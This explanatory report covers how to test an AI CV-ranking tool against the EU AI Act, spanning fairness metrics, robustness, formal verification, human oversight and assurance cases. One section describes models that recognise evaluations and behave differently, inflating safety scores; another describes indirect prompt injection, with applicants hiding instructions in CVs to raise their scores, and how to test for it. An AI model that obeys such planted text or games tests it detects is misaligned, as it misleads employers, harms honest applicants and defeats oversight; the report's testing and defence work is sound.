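The tool is fair in the sense that its error rates are equal for both groups, but it recommends applicants from group A almost twice as often, for an impact ratio of 0.52, and its recommendations are less reliable for group B. If the company required 50 recommendations from each group, it would need 24 more from group B, where only two qualified applicants have not already been recommended. At least 22 of the extra recommendations would go to unqualified people, and the false-positive rate for group B would rise from 10% to at least 37.5%.

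Better engineering can't generally remove the conflict. When the share of qualified people differs between groups, a tool that makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group will generally give recommendations that are more reliable for some groups than for others. The exceptions are special cases, such as a tool that never recommends an unqualified person.

*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known dispute of this kind, over COMPAS, an American system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, found it discriminatory because Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to be wrongly labelled high-risk and less likely to be wrongly labelled low-risk. Critics of ProPublica's analysis replied that a given score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Both findings can be correct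 when recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups. The two sides disagreed about which measure should matter, and the developer never published its reasons for choosing one.

None of these measures shows that a system complies with discrimination law. Under EU law, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The gap in selection rates may help an applicant establish the disadvantage. Equal error rates may help the employer justify the practice, but a court can still ask whether the job criteria were necessary, whether a less harmful method existed, and whether the experts' labels reflected old prejudices. Kaas and colleagues describe a rule that forces the numbers to match by selecting one woman for every man, which satisfies a statistical measure without fixing the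 biased model. Such a rule could itself be unlawful sex discrimination.

The forthcoming bias standard may not settle the choice. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes its scope as including bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and deployer according to their own specification, which may differ from the bias that the law forbids. I would not expect one number to be enough for the ranking tool. The company should report false negatives, false positives and selection rates for each group, and explain in writing why it set a limit on false negatives.

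### Systems built on language models

The ranking tool runs on another developer's language model, which makes leakage harder to rule out. The supplier trained the model on vast amounts of text and may not disclose what it included. If it included a public benchmark's questions and answers, which engineers call contamination, a high score on that benchmark may reflect memorisation. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave models descriptions of software faults without the code and asked them to name the faulty file. The best result was 76% on a well-known benchmark but 53% on projects outside it. The gap suggests memorisation, although the projects may also have differed in difficulty.

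A public benchmark score is therefore weak evidence for the ranking tool. It would be weak even without contamination, because no general benchmark measures wrongful rejections for administrative jobs in Ireland. The company should test on private applications written after the supplier trained the model, and its contract should bar the supplier from training on them. If the company uses older applications, it should at least remove names, because the model's training data may include information about the applicants' later careers.

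Language models can also give different answers to the same input. The company should run each application through the model several times and decide beforehand how to count mixed results. Five runs on each of 400 applications still give only 400 cases, and counting them as 2,000 would make the upper bound misleadingly low.

Using a second language model to decide who is qualified would save the company from reading 2,000 applications, but it would add that model's biases to the test. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants whose CVs came from the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written CVs. If the second model is from the same family as the ranking tool, it could share this preference, and the test would then count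 the tool's mistakes as correct.

An automated grader can still save work if the company first compares its judgements with the experts' on a random sample, separately for each group and for CVs written with and without AI. Its error rate needs to be far below the 5% that the company is trying to measure. Otherwise the experts should make the judgements that decide whether the tool passes, and the grader can help find applications worth rechecking.

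## Testing robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight

The ranking tool wrongly rejected 3% of qualified applicants in a test where it could read every CV, no applicant tried to trick it, and nobody relied on a recruiter to catch its mistakes. Real hiring doesn't always meet these conditions. Under Articles 14 and 15 of the AI Act, the company also needs evidence about how the tool handles faults and attacks, and about how people oversee it.

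### Faults and attacks

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers deliberate attempts to change what a system does. Nolte, Rateike and Finck separate the two duties by cause in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*. A CV-screening tool that misreads a CV because of its two-column layout has a robustness problem. If an applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to recommend them, the problem is one of cybersecurity, even if the score is wrong by the same amount.

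A system must be "as resilient as possible" against faults, but simply "resilient" against attacks. Read literally, the duty on attacks is stricter because it makes no allowance for what is feasible. But no provider can foresee every attack, and Article 15(5) requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". An authority could therefore hardly treat one successful attack as proof of a breach, though it could fairly ask why the provider had not tested for an attack that was already well known.

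Both duties apply to the whole system, but machine-learning research mostly measures the robustness of models. Besides its language model, the ranking tool has a program that extracts text from files, a cut-off and an interface for recruiters. If the extraction program drops the second page of a CV, the language model cannot take that page into account, however robust it is.

As with accuracy, the Act gives no figure for robustness or cybersecurity. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that the Act's definition of robustness and the related provisions are still not specific enough, despite the work on standards. In their questionnaire, Punzi and colleagues ask providers for a numerical threshold for each, so providers have to choose these limits too.

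### What each kind of evidence can prove

| Evidence | What the tester does | What a good result supports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Changes the conditions, such as file format, workload or a failed component | An error rate under those conditions | No information about conditions nobody tried |
| Adversarial test | Searches for inputs that make the system fail | The system withstood these attacks by these testers | Another attacker may find what they missed |
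| Statistical certificate | Samples many random variations of an input and calculates a bound | The answer stays the same within a set distance, with stated confidence | Covers one input and one kind of variation |
| Formal verification | Uses a program to reason about every input in a defined set | No input in the set breaks the property | Feasible mainly for small networks; covers only the property as written |

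Stress tests are the easiest to interpret, provided they have a pass mark. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues includes a useful type of stress test, fault injection, in which engineers deliberately break part of a system under controlled conditions. For the ranking tool, they could cut the connection to the language model halfway through a batch. A safe tool would hold the unread applications for a recruiter, while a badly designed one might score them zero and reject them all.

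Adversarial testing is the best way to find failures, but it is weak evidence that none exist. Suppose testers make 300 attempts to manipulate the tool and none works. If those attempts were a random sample of the attacks the tool will face, the company could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks would succeed. But the sample is not random, because the testers tried only the attacks they thought of in the time they had. The 1% bound therefore does not cover new kinds of attack.

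Even a 1% attack success rate may be too high, because attackers can try again. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A red-team report should therefore give the number of testers, their skills, the time they spent, their access to the system and the kinds of attack they tried. A finding of no critical issues is close to worthless without those details.

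A common way to produce a statistical certificate is randomised smoothing. The tester adds random noise to one input, such as an image, thousands of times, and the smoothed system gives whichever answer comes up most often. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, that answer cannot change within a distance of:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

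Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The tester has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a confidence such as 99.9%. It also covers only the smoothed system, so it doesn't apply if the provider ships the ordinary version.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification replaces sampling with proof. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness:

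for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

The network is f, x is an input such as a photograph, and x′ is an altered copy. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. In words, if no pixel changes by more than ε, the network gives the same answer. The proof covers every such copy, including ones that no tester would think of.

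Such proofs are hard to find. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually use approximations that are "sound but incomplete". In principle, these verifiers never approve a false property, but they sometimes leave a true one undecided.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between tools that verify neural networks. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the specified property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million learned parameters. The vision transformers, whose design is closer to that of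 a language model, had only about 70,000.

Obtaining these guarantees also lowers accuracy. For one benchmark, researchers trained networks to be easy to verify, then tried to prove local robustness on 10,000 small test images. The best-certified network classified 83.5% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove that the answer was both correct and robust to changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale, which a person would barely notice, for only 66.0%. A comparable network trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier certified 35.5%.

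Verification is even harder for text. In the competition's sentence classifier, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. To set a problem, researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw the smallest box that contains the resulting lists, and ask whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A proof would cover the small network but not the language model, which might turn some other rewording into a point outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

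A language model can't be checked directly on every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts that are ten fragments long. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can only query the model may, in the worst case, have to try every text in the set being verified. It argues that practical verification needs a set of inputs with some structure to reason about. The ranking tool's applications don't have that structure as a set, so its maker shouldn't promise a formal proof for the whole tool. A proof might be possible for a small component, such as a network that combines five sub-scores into a final score.

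Verifiers are software too, and may be wrong. The tool that came fourth in the competition returned 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner returned one. The organisers now include problems with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that approve properties that don't hold. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check. An assessor who sees a "formally verified" label should ask which tool produced it and whether a second tool agrees.

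A proof of local robustness doesn't show that the network gives the right answer. A tool that rejected everybody would satisfy the property for any ε, and a tool that consistently undervalued people with career breaks could satisfy it too. Choosing ε is also a problem, because a small change in the numbers can be a large change in meaning. Adding "not" to "I have managed a budget" reverses the claim, while rewriting the whole CV may leave the applicant's qualifications unchanged. Formal verification can confirm that a network meets its specification, but not that the specification describes what applicants and employers need.

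### Testing the ranking tool with altered CVs

To test how the tool handles ordinary variation, the company can start with the 388 qualified applicants whom the tool recommended. The company makes several copies of each CV with the same content: a plain document, a two-column layout, a scan, a version with dates written differently, and one with a few spelling mistakes. The tool fails on an applicant if any copy falls below the cut-off. Suppose the company requires 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than 2%. The tool then passes if it fails on no more than three of the 388 applicants.

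Since the model's answers vary from run to run, some applicants near the cut-off would fail even if layout made no difference. The company should also run unaltered copies the same number of times. If six applicants fail with altered copies and five with unaltered ones, the layout is probably not the problem, but the tool is still too erratic to meet the limit. The company should also check who fails. A tool that makes more errors on scans may do more harm to people who don't own a computer and photograph a printed CV instead.

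Security testing needs to cover CVs that contain instructions aimed at the model. Engineers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants text in material the model will process, rather than prompting the model directly. Applicants are allowed to upload a CV but not to set their own score, so it is reasonable to treat the attack as the unauthorised manipulation that Article 15(5) describes.

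*Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) gives an example of a test environment in which a language model acts as a recruitment assistant and assesses three candidates against a detailed description of a data science job. The experiment compares standard models with reasoning models. A scenario with three candidates can show that an attack is possible, but the company also needs to know how often the attack works.

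The company could take the CVs of 300 unqualified applicants whom the tool rejects and make two copies of each. One copy would contain an instruction to the model, and the other a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. If applicants rise above the cut-off only with the instruction, the attack has worked. The company should vary the wording and position of the instructions, and have someone who did not build the defences write them.

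The company also has to test the defences for false alarms. An honest applicant for an office job may mention that they write instructions for the firm's chatbot. If a filter mistakes this for an attack and quietly rejects the CV, the company has improved its cybersecurity result by making its accuracy worse. Any qualified applicant the filter rejects should count towards the 5% limit on wrongful rejections.

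Article 15(5) lists further attacks, including tampering with training data or purchased components and extracting confidential information. For the ranking tool, testers should check whether one applicant's CV can make the tool reveal details about another, and whether fake applications could influence a later version. The company also needs ordinary security testing, because an intruder who can edit the database could change the results without fooling the model.

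### Whether people correct the tool

A provider can't answer all these problems by pointing out that the recruiter can always overrule the tool, because an override button doesn't show that recruiters correct mistakes. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The experimental record should worry anyone who relies on the button. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview, and analysed 1,526 such decisions. Each set contained two White candidates and two from another racial group, all similarly qualified, plus one clearly unsuitable candidate to check that participants were paying attention. Participants had four minutes. For high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

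| Simulated AI advice | Chance of choosing mostly White candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% |
| Always favours White candidates | 90% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% |
| Always favours the other group | 9% |

The most biased advice moved choices by about 40 percentage points in either direction. In some conditions, even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it to a considerable extent.

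Wilson and colleagues drew their participants from an online research platform and did not select them for experience in recruitment. They also made the candidates equally good, so following the advice was never an identifiable mistake in a single case. This limits what the study shows about catching plain errors. It also makes the result on discrimination more troubling, because the bias was visible only across many decisions and a recruiter looking at one shortlist could not have seen it.

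In a study by the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with fair or biased recommendations. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, and were just as likely to follow it when it was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination.

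In medicine, the effect of wrong AI advice on human judgement varies widely between studies. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with deliberately wrong AI advice. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of cases correctly when the advice was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. But in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts examining tissue samples abandoned a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in only 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

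Part of the variation may come from the choice of participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did tasks that matched their real work. Several of the studies with clear effects used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The mammogram study is an exception. Because the results vary so much, the company can't apply a figure from the literature to recruiters and has to run its own study.

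### A study of recruiters

The company could enlist 80 working recruiters from its customers and randomly assign half to use the tool and half to work without it. Each would read 250 past applications over a week, at a normal pace and with the usual interruptions. Using past applications means that no real applicant loses an interview because of the experiment.

In five cases in each recruiter's batch, the tool's screen marks an applicant "not recommended" whom the independent experts judged clearly qualified. The recruiters know that the company is studying their decisions, but not which cases contain these seeded errors. Keeping the errors rare makes the study more realistic. Fewer than 1% of the ranking tool's rejections were wrong in its accuracy test, whereas 30% of the advice in the mammogram experiment was wrong. Reviewers who see many mistakes early on may start to distrust a tool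 and check it more carefully than they would at work.

Suppose the study produces these results for the 200 seeded applicants:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter opens the application | 70 (35%) | 200 (100%) |
| Recruiter notices that the applicant may be qualified | 52 (26%) | 188 (94%) |
| Recruiter puts the applicant forward | 44 (22%) | 184 (92%) |

The detection rate is 26% and the override rate is 22%. If the seeded errors resemble the tool's real ones, recruiters would reduce its wrongful rejections from 3% to about 2.3% of qualified applicants. That helps a little, but the company couldn't honestly call the recruiter an effective safeguard. Recruiters in the comparison group, who worked without the tool, put forward 92% of the same people, so the cases weren't unusually difficult.

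In this breakdown, most recruiters who opened an application noticed the problem, so training them to read more critically would achieve little. The tool should instead show them some rejected applications. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment that supports this, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort.

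The company should also count how often recruiters overrule the tool when it is right, because a recruiter who put every candidate forward would catch every seeded error but provide no oversight. The 200 decisions come from only 40 people, so they are not 200 independent cases.

A comparison group also prevents the company from blaming the tool for mistakes that people would have made anyway. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists' diagnoses matched a wrong AI prediction 93 times. In 81 of those cases, the diagnosis had already been wrong without AI. The other 12 diagnoses had been correct and became wrong after the pathologist saw the prediction.

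One week may be too short. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they get used to it. They divide the total effect of a tool into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose recruiters put forward 92% of qualified applicants without the tool, 95% on their first day with it, and 90% after two months. The immediate effect is +3 percentage points, the habituation effect is −5, and the total effect is −2. A one-day trial would have shown only the improvement. To separate the effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some people the tool throughout, giving others no access to it, and having the rest start or stop using it at random times. The results of those who stop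 also show whether recruiters have become worse at reading CVs on their own.

None of this would catch the kind of bias Wilson and colleagues studied, because no individual decision looks wrong. To catch it, the employer needs someone who sees selection rates by group across hundreds of decisions and has the authority to suspend the tool. The company can test this oversight too, by adding a bias to a set of past results and measuring how long the reviewer takes to report it.

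### When a model recognises a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving the same way in the test as in use, which is no longer a safe assumption for language models. A model that can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call "evaluation awareness", may behave differently in the test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures this ability in frontier models, notes that a model may behave better than in use because it is being tested, or worse because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

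*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a frontier model stated so often that it was being tested that an outside evaluator considered the results unreliable and declined to issue an alignment assessment, leaving the developer without that evidence.

Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), studies have linked models' spontaneous remarks about being tested to more refusals and inflated safety scores. In other experiments, altering a model's internal representation of being tested changed how readily it complied with harmful requests, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study in which such remarks had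 little effect on reasoning models' behaviour. The test's suspected purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes suspicion of a capability test from suspicion of a safety test, and warns that a single overall rate can hide changes in the kind of suspicion that matters.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose an acceptable model passes a safety test 95% of the time, and an unacceptable one passes 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise the test. If the unacceptable model recognises the test with probability r, and then always behaves well, its chance of passing is:

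r + (1 − r) × 0.10

The value of a pass as evidence depends on how much likelier it is from an acceptable model:

- if r = 0, a pass is 9.5 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.10)
- if r = 0.5, it is 1.7 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.55)
- if r = 0.9, the two are almost equally likely (0.95 ÷ 0.91)

When the model's recognition rate, r, is 0.9, passing the test is almost no evidence that the model is acceptable. More test cases of the same kind won't help, because the model can recognise those too. Failing the test is also weaker evidence that the model is unacceptable. The unacceptable model is 18 times as likely to fail as the acceptable one if r = 0, but only 1.8 times as likely if r = 0.9.

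The ranking tool is less likely to detect its accuracy test than a typical safety test, because the inputs are real applications in their usual form. The paired tests for discrimination are more of a concern, because a language model that receives both copies of a CV together may well detect the test. The company should submit the copies separately, among ordinary applications and through the software customers use. It should also compare the tool's test scores with its scores on live applications from similar people. If the tool treats two groups alike in the test but not in use, the test result shouldn't count in its favour.

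## Building the technical file and the argument that connects evidence to law

After testing, the company that makes the ranking tool has an accuracy report, results for altered and manipulated CVs, and a study of how recruiters use the tool. Before release, it must turn this material into technical documentation. Article 11 of the AI Act (amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page) requires the file to "demonstrate" that the system complies with Articles 8 to 15 and to give authorities the information they need to assess that compliance.

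### What goes into the file

Annex IV sets the minimum contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the entries that bear most directly on testing are:

- the system's intended purpose and version;
- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used;
- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data;
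- the metrics for accuracy, robustness and other requirements, and for possible discrimination;
- all test reports, each with a date and the signatures of those responsible, together with the logs;
- the expected accuracy, overall and for specific groups, with the system's known limitations;
- a description of why the metrics suit the system;
- the harmonised standards that the provider applied or, if it applied none, how it met the requirements without them.

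The entry on test reports covers "all" reports, so if the tool fails one test and passes the next after a repair, both reports belong in the file. An assessor who sees only the passing report can't tell how many attempts came before it.

The technical file has to demonstrate compliance with Article 9, and Article 9(8) requires thresholds. The company should therefore include the 5% limit on wrongful rejections, the date the manager approved it, and the reasons for it. Annex IV doesn't mention thresholds, so a provider that relied on it alone could name its metrics and explain why they are suitable but leave the thresholds out.

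The annex requires a description of the test data, so the company doesn't have to put 2,000 people's CVs in the file. If it wants the test to be repeatable, it will need to keep the CVs elsewhere, as far as data protection law allows.

The provider must keep the file for ten years after releasing the system (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). It must keep the quality management documents, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body for the same period (activeMind.legal, *Article 18*). Everyone who ran the tests may have left the company by then, so the provider should write the file for a reader who can't ask them questions.

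Small and medium-sized enterprises may present the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees. The Commission must draw up a form for this purpose, which companies choosing the option must use and notified bodies must accept. As of December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the form. A company that uses it will still have to demonstrate that its AI system complies.

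### Why a folder of reports is not enough

Suppose the company completes every entry and hands over a folder containing a signed report that the tool wrongly rejected 12 of 400 qualified applicants. An assessor may still wonder why 5% is an appropriate limit, whether those 400 people resemble next year's applicants, and how well an expert's opinion of a CV predicts ability to do the job. If the company hasn't written down the answers, each assessor has to guess them.

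Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe the same gap in machine safety. An auditor can check every document that a safety standard requires, but the argument that these documents show the machine is safe remains implicit. That argument relies on assumptions the committee made when it wrote the standard, such as that safety functions are fairly simple. If a manufacturer uses a neural network for a safety function, that assumption fails, but the manufacturer can still produce the same documents.

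Machine-learning classifiers also tend to make too many errors for the strictest safety level, at which a function must fail less than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Adler and Klaes put the classifiers' usual error rate between one in ten and one in 1,000, even with many precautions. They conclude that a manufacturer can't rely on a standard list of precautions for AI and has to argue that the ones it chose are sufficient for the particular system.

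Annex IV requires parts of such an argument, including the assumptions and the suitability of the metrics. But it lists them as separate entries, so a provider could complete each one without connecting it to a test result.

### An assurance case for the ranking tool

An assurance case makes the connections explicit. In Adler and Klaes's account, each step of reasoning states that a claim is true if its subclaims are true and the related assumptions hold.

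The company starts with the top claim that *the ranking tool has an appropriate level of accuracy for its intended purpose*, which matches one legal phrase (Article 15(1)). "The tool complies with the AI Act" would be too broad to argue for in a single case, so robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight need separate cases.

The context comes next and limits the company's claim to one version of the tool, administrative jobs in Ireland, applications in English and a fixed cut-off. The claim does not cover nurses or applicants in Spain.

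The company then splits the top claim into three subclaims: a 5% limit on wrongful rejections is appropriate, the tool meets that limit overall, and the tool meets it in every relevant group. The first subclaim extends the argument from verification to validation. A full case would add a subclaim for the second requirement, that enough of the recommended applicants are qualified.

The company puts its evidence under each subclaim. The evidence for the limit is the signed approval and the finding that recruiters working alone wrongly reject 8% of qualified applicants. The evidence for the other two subclaims is the test report and the breakdown by group.

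Assumptions are the hardest part because people rarely notice their own. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It relies on body heat showing through clothing, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. The ranking tool's maker assumes that the test applicants resemble future ones and that the experts' judgement is a fair stand-in for ability to do the job.

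Finally, the company records its reasons for doubt. The most serious is that the test included too few applicants over 55 to show that the tool meets the limit for them.

### The case in Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most widely used graphical notation for them. A rectangle holds a "goal", which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", the reasoning that divides a goal into smaller ones. A circle holds a "solution", which is a piece of evidence. Solid-headed arrows connect a claim to its support, and hollow-headed arrows connect it to its context. A hollow diamond marks a goal that still needs work. An extension lets a critic attach a challenge to any part of the argument.

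In text, with indentation in place of arrows, the ranking tool's case looks like this:

```
G1  GOAL: accuracy is appropriate for the purpose (Art. 15(1))
    C1  CONTEXT: this version; administrative jobs in Ireland;
        applications in English; fixed cut-off
    S1  STRATEGY: justify the limit, then show the tool meets it
        A1  ASSUMPTION: experts' judgement is a fair stand-in
            for ability to do the job
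        A2  ASSUMPTION: test applicants resemble future ones

        G2  GOAL: a 5% limit on wrongful rejections is right
            Sn1  EVIDENCE: signed approval; recruiters' own 8%
        G3  GOAL: the tool meets the limit overall
            Sn2  EVIDENCE: 12 errors in 400; upper bound 4.8%
        G4  GOAL: the tool meets the limit in every group
            Sn3  EVIDENCE: error rates by group
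            D1   CHALLENGE: over-55s, 2 errors in 40;
                 upper bound 14.9%
            [still needs work]
```

The case shows that the result for older applicants, which might be one row in an appendix in the folder, undermines a claim that the top claim depends on, so the manager can't honestly approve G1. The company has to collect more applications from people over 55. If it then finds 10 errors among 400 qualified older applicants, the upper bound falls to about 4.2% and the company can answer the challenge. The doubt about groups that are always too small to test, such as people with rare disabilities, should stay in the case.

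### When an assumption breaks

Suppose the company had more customers in Britain than in Ireland and took its 2,000 test applications from British employers. On those applications the tool wrongly rejected 3% of qualified people. In Ireland, half of the qualified applicants list Irish qualifications that the tool undervalues, and it wrongly rejects 9% of them:

(0.5 × 9%) + (0.5 × 3%) = 6%

The tool fails its 5% limit in Ireland, although every figure in the signed report is correct. The step from the report to G3 is mistaken because it depends on A2, which is false. G4 also depends on A2, so this one false assumption removes the support for two of the three subclaims.

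Yu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of challenge, called defeaters in GSN. A rebuttal is a counter-argument with its own support, such as an audit in Ireland that finds 6% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected. An undercutting defeater is a further fact that weakens the argument, such as the test applicants being British. The second kind is easy to miss because it doesn't change the test result.

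The company can guard against this by treating A2 as a claim that needs its own evidence. It could compare the test applicants with recent Irish ones by qualification, region, age and previous employer. Even a rough comparison would have shown that hardly any of the test CVs mentioned the Leaving Certificate, Ireland's main school-leaving exam.

### Whether the law requires an assurance case

The AI Act does not require an assurance case, and neither Article 11 nor Annex IV mentions one. A provider would struggle to "demonstrate" compliance without some argument for how its evidence meets each provision, but it may write that argument in ordinary prose instead of drawing a diagram.

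Some older regimes require a safety case, which is an assurance case whose top claim is about safety. British law has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s. Yu and colleagues name two US agencies, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, among the bodies that promote assurance cases, which is weaker than requiring them.

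The newest example is the first set of global rules for driverless vehicles, which a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted on 24 June 2026. The rules use what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) calls a safety-case approach. Under the proposal behind one of the two adopted texts, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must test the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire task of driving. According to UN News (2026), the manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, and its virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

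According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in use than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. By contrast, Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires thresholds, and no article requires an assurance case. The UN approach makes sense for driving, where nobody can list every situation in advance, but it gives an authority fewer fixed numbers to rely on when it finds a manufacturer's argument unconvincing.

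The two texts also differ in legal force. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and it covers categories including cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries must adopt into their own law before it binds manufacturers. The EU and the United States both endorsed the rules, according to a UN official quoted in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), but an American manufacturer has no duty to write a safety case until its own regulator acts.

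Reports conflict on the start date of the UN rules for self-driving cars, perhaps because they describe different texts. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027, while ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives a date about a month after adoption.

### The paperwork objection

In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) found it full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor left about 40% of the hazards open.

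Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writes in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook other evidence. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

The ranking tool's maker faces the same temptation. Its engineers know which claim they have to support and when the product is due to launch. They could have made G4 look well supported by grouping applicants over 55 with everyone else over 40.

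Length makes this worse. Yu and colleagues mention that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers who have to search that much material for the argument may comment mainly on its presentation.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that authors should write the counter-arguments into the case, as in D1 for older applicants. An assessor can then see whether anyone looked for problems, and should be suspicious of a case with forty claims and no challenges. But an author can list weak challenges and answer them all, so someone else should choose them. The company could pay a team outside the product group to challenge the case, and judge that team by the flaws it finds.

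Appointing an independent adviser does not guarantee proper scrutiny either. The Nimrod programme had one, and Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had failed to check the contractor's work properly.

The people affected by a system can be useful critics too. In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed to the Council of Europe a type of assurance case that is meant to be accessible to those people. A project team sets goals such as fairness, takes actions to achieve them, and compiles evidence of those actions. Minutes of a workshop on bias show that the workshop took place, but not whether the tool is fair. A trade union reading the ranking tool's case would want to know how many qualified people the tool turned away.

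The company should also state how confident it is in each part of the case. If it is 90% sure of each of three independent assumptions, it should be only about 73% sure that all three hold (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The 90% figures are judgements, and an optimistic team will set them too high. Still, the exercise discourages the company from treating the 95% confidence level of its accuracy test, which accounts only for sampling error, as confidence in the whole argument.

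These replies answer much of Leveson's objection, because a case that includes serious challenges is partly a search for reasons the system is unsafe. They don't remove the pressure on people who are paid to finish the case. But a company that hands over documents with no argument is under the same pressure, and its bias is harder for an outsider to spot.

### Language models as authors and reviewers

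Writing and maintaining a large assurance case can take several months, so researchers have tried automating the work with language models. Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues built a program that searches a company's documents and drafts a case for a given legal requirement (*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, 2026). They tried it on a wildfire monitoring system that has to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

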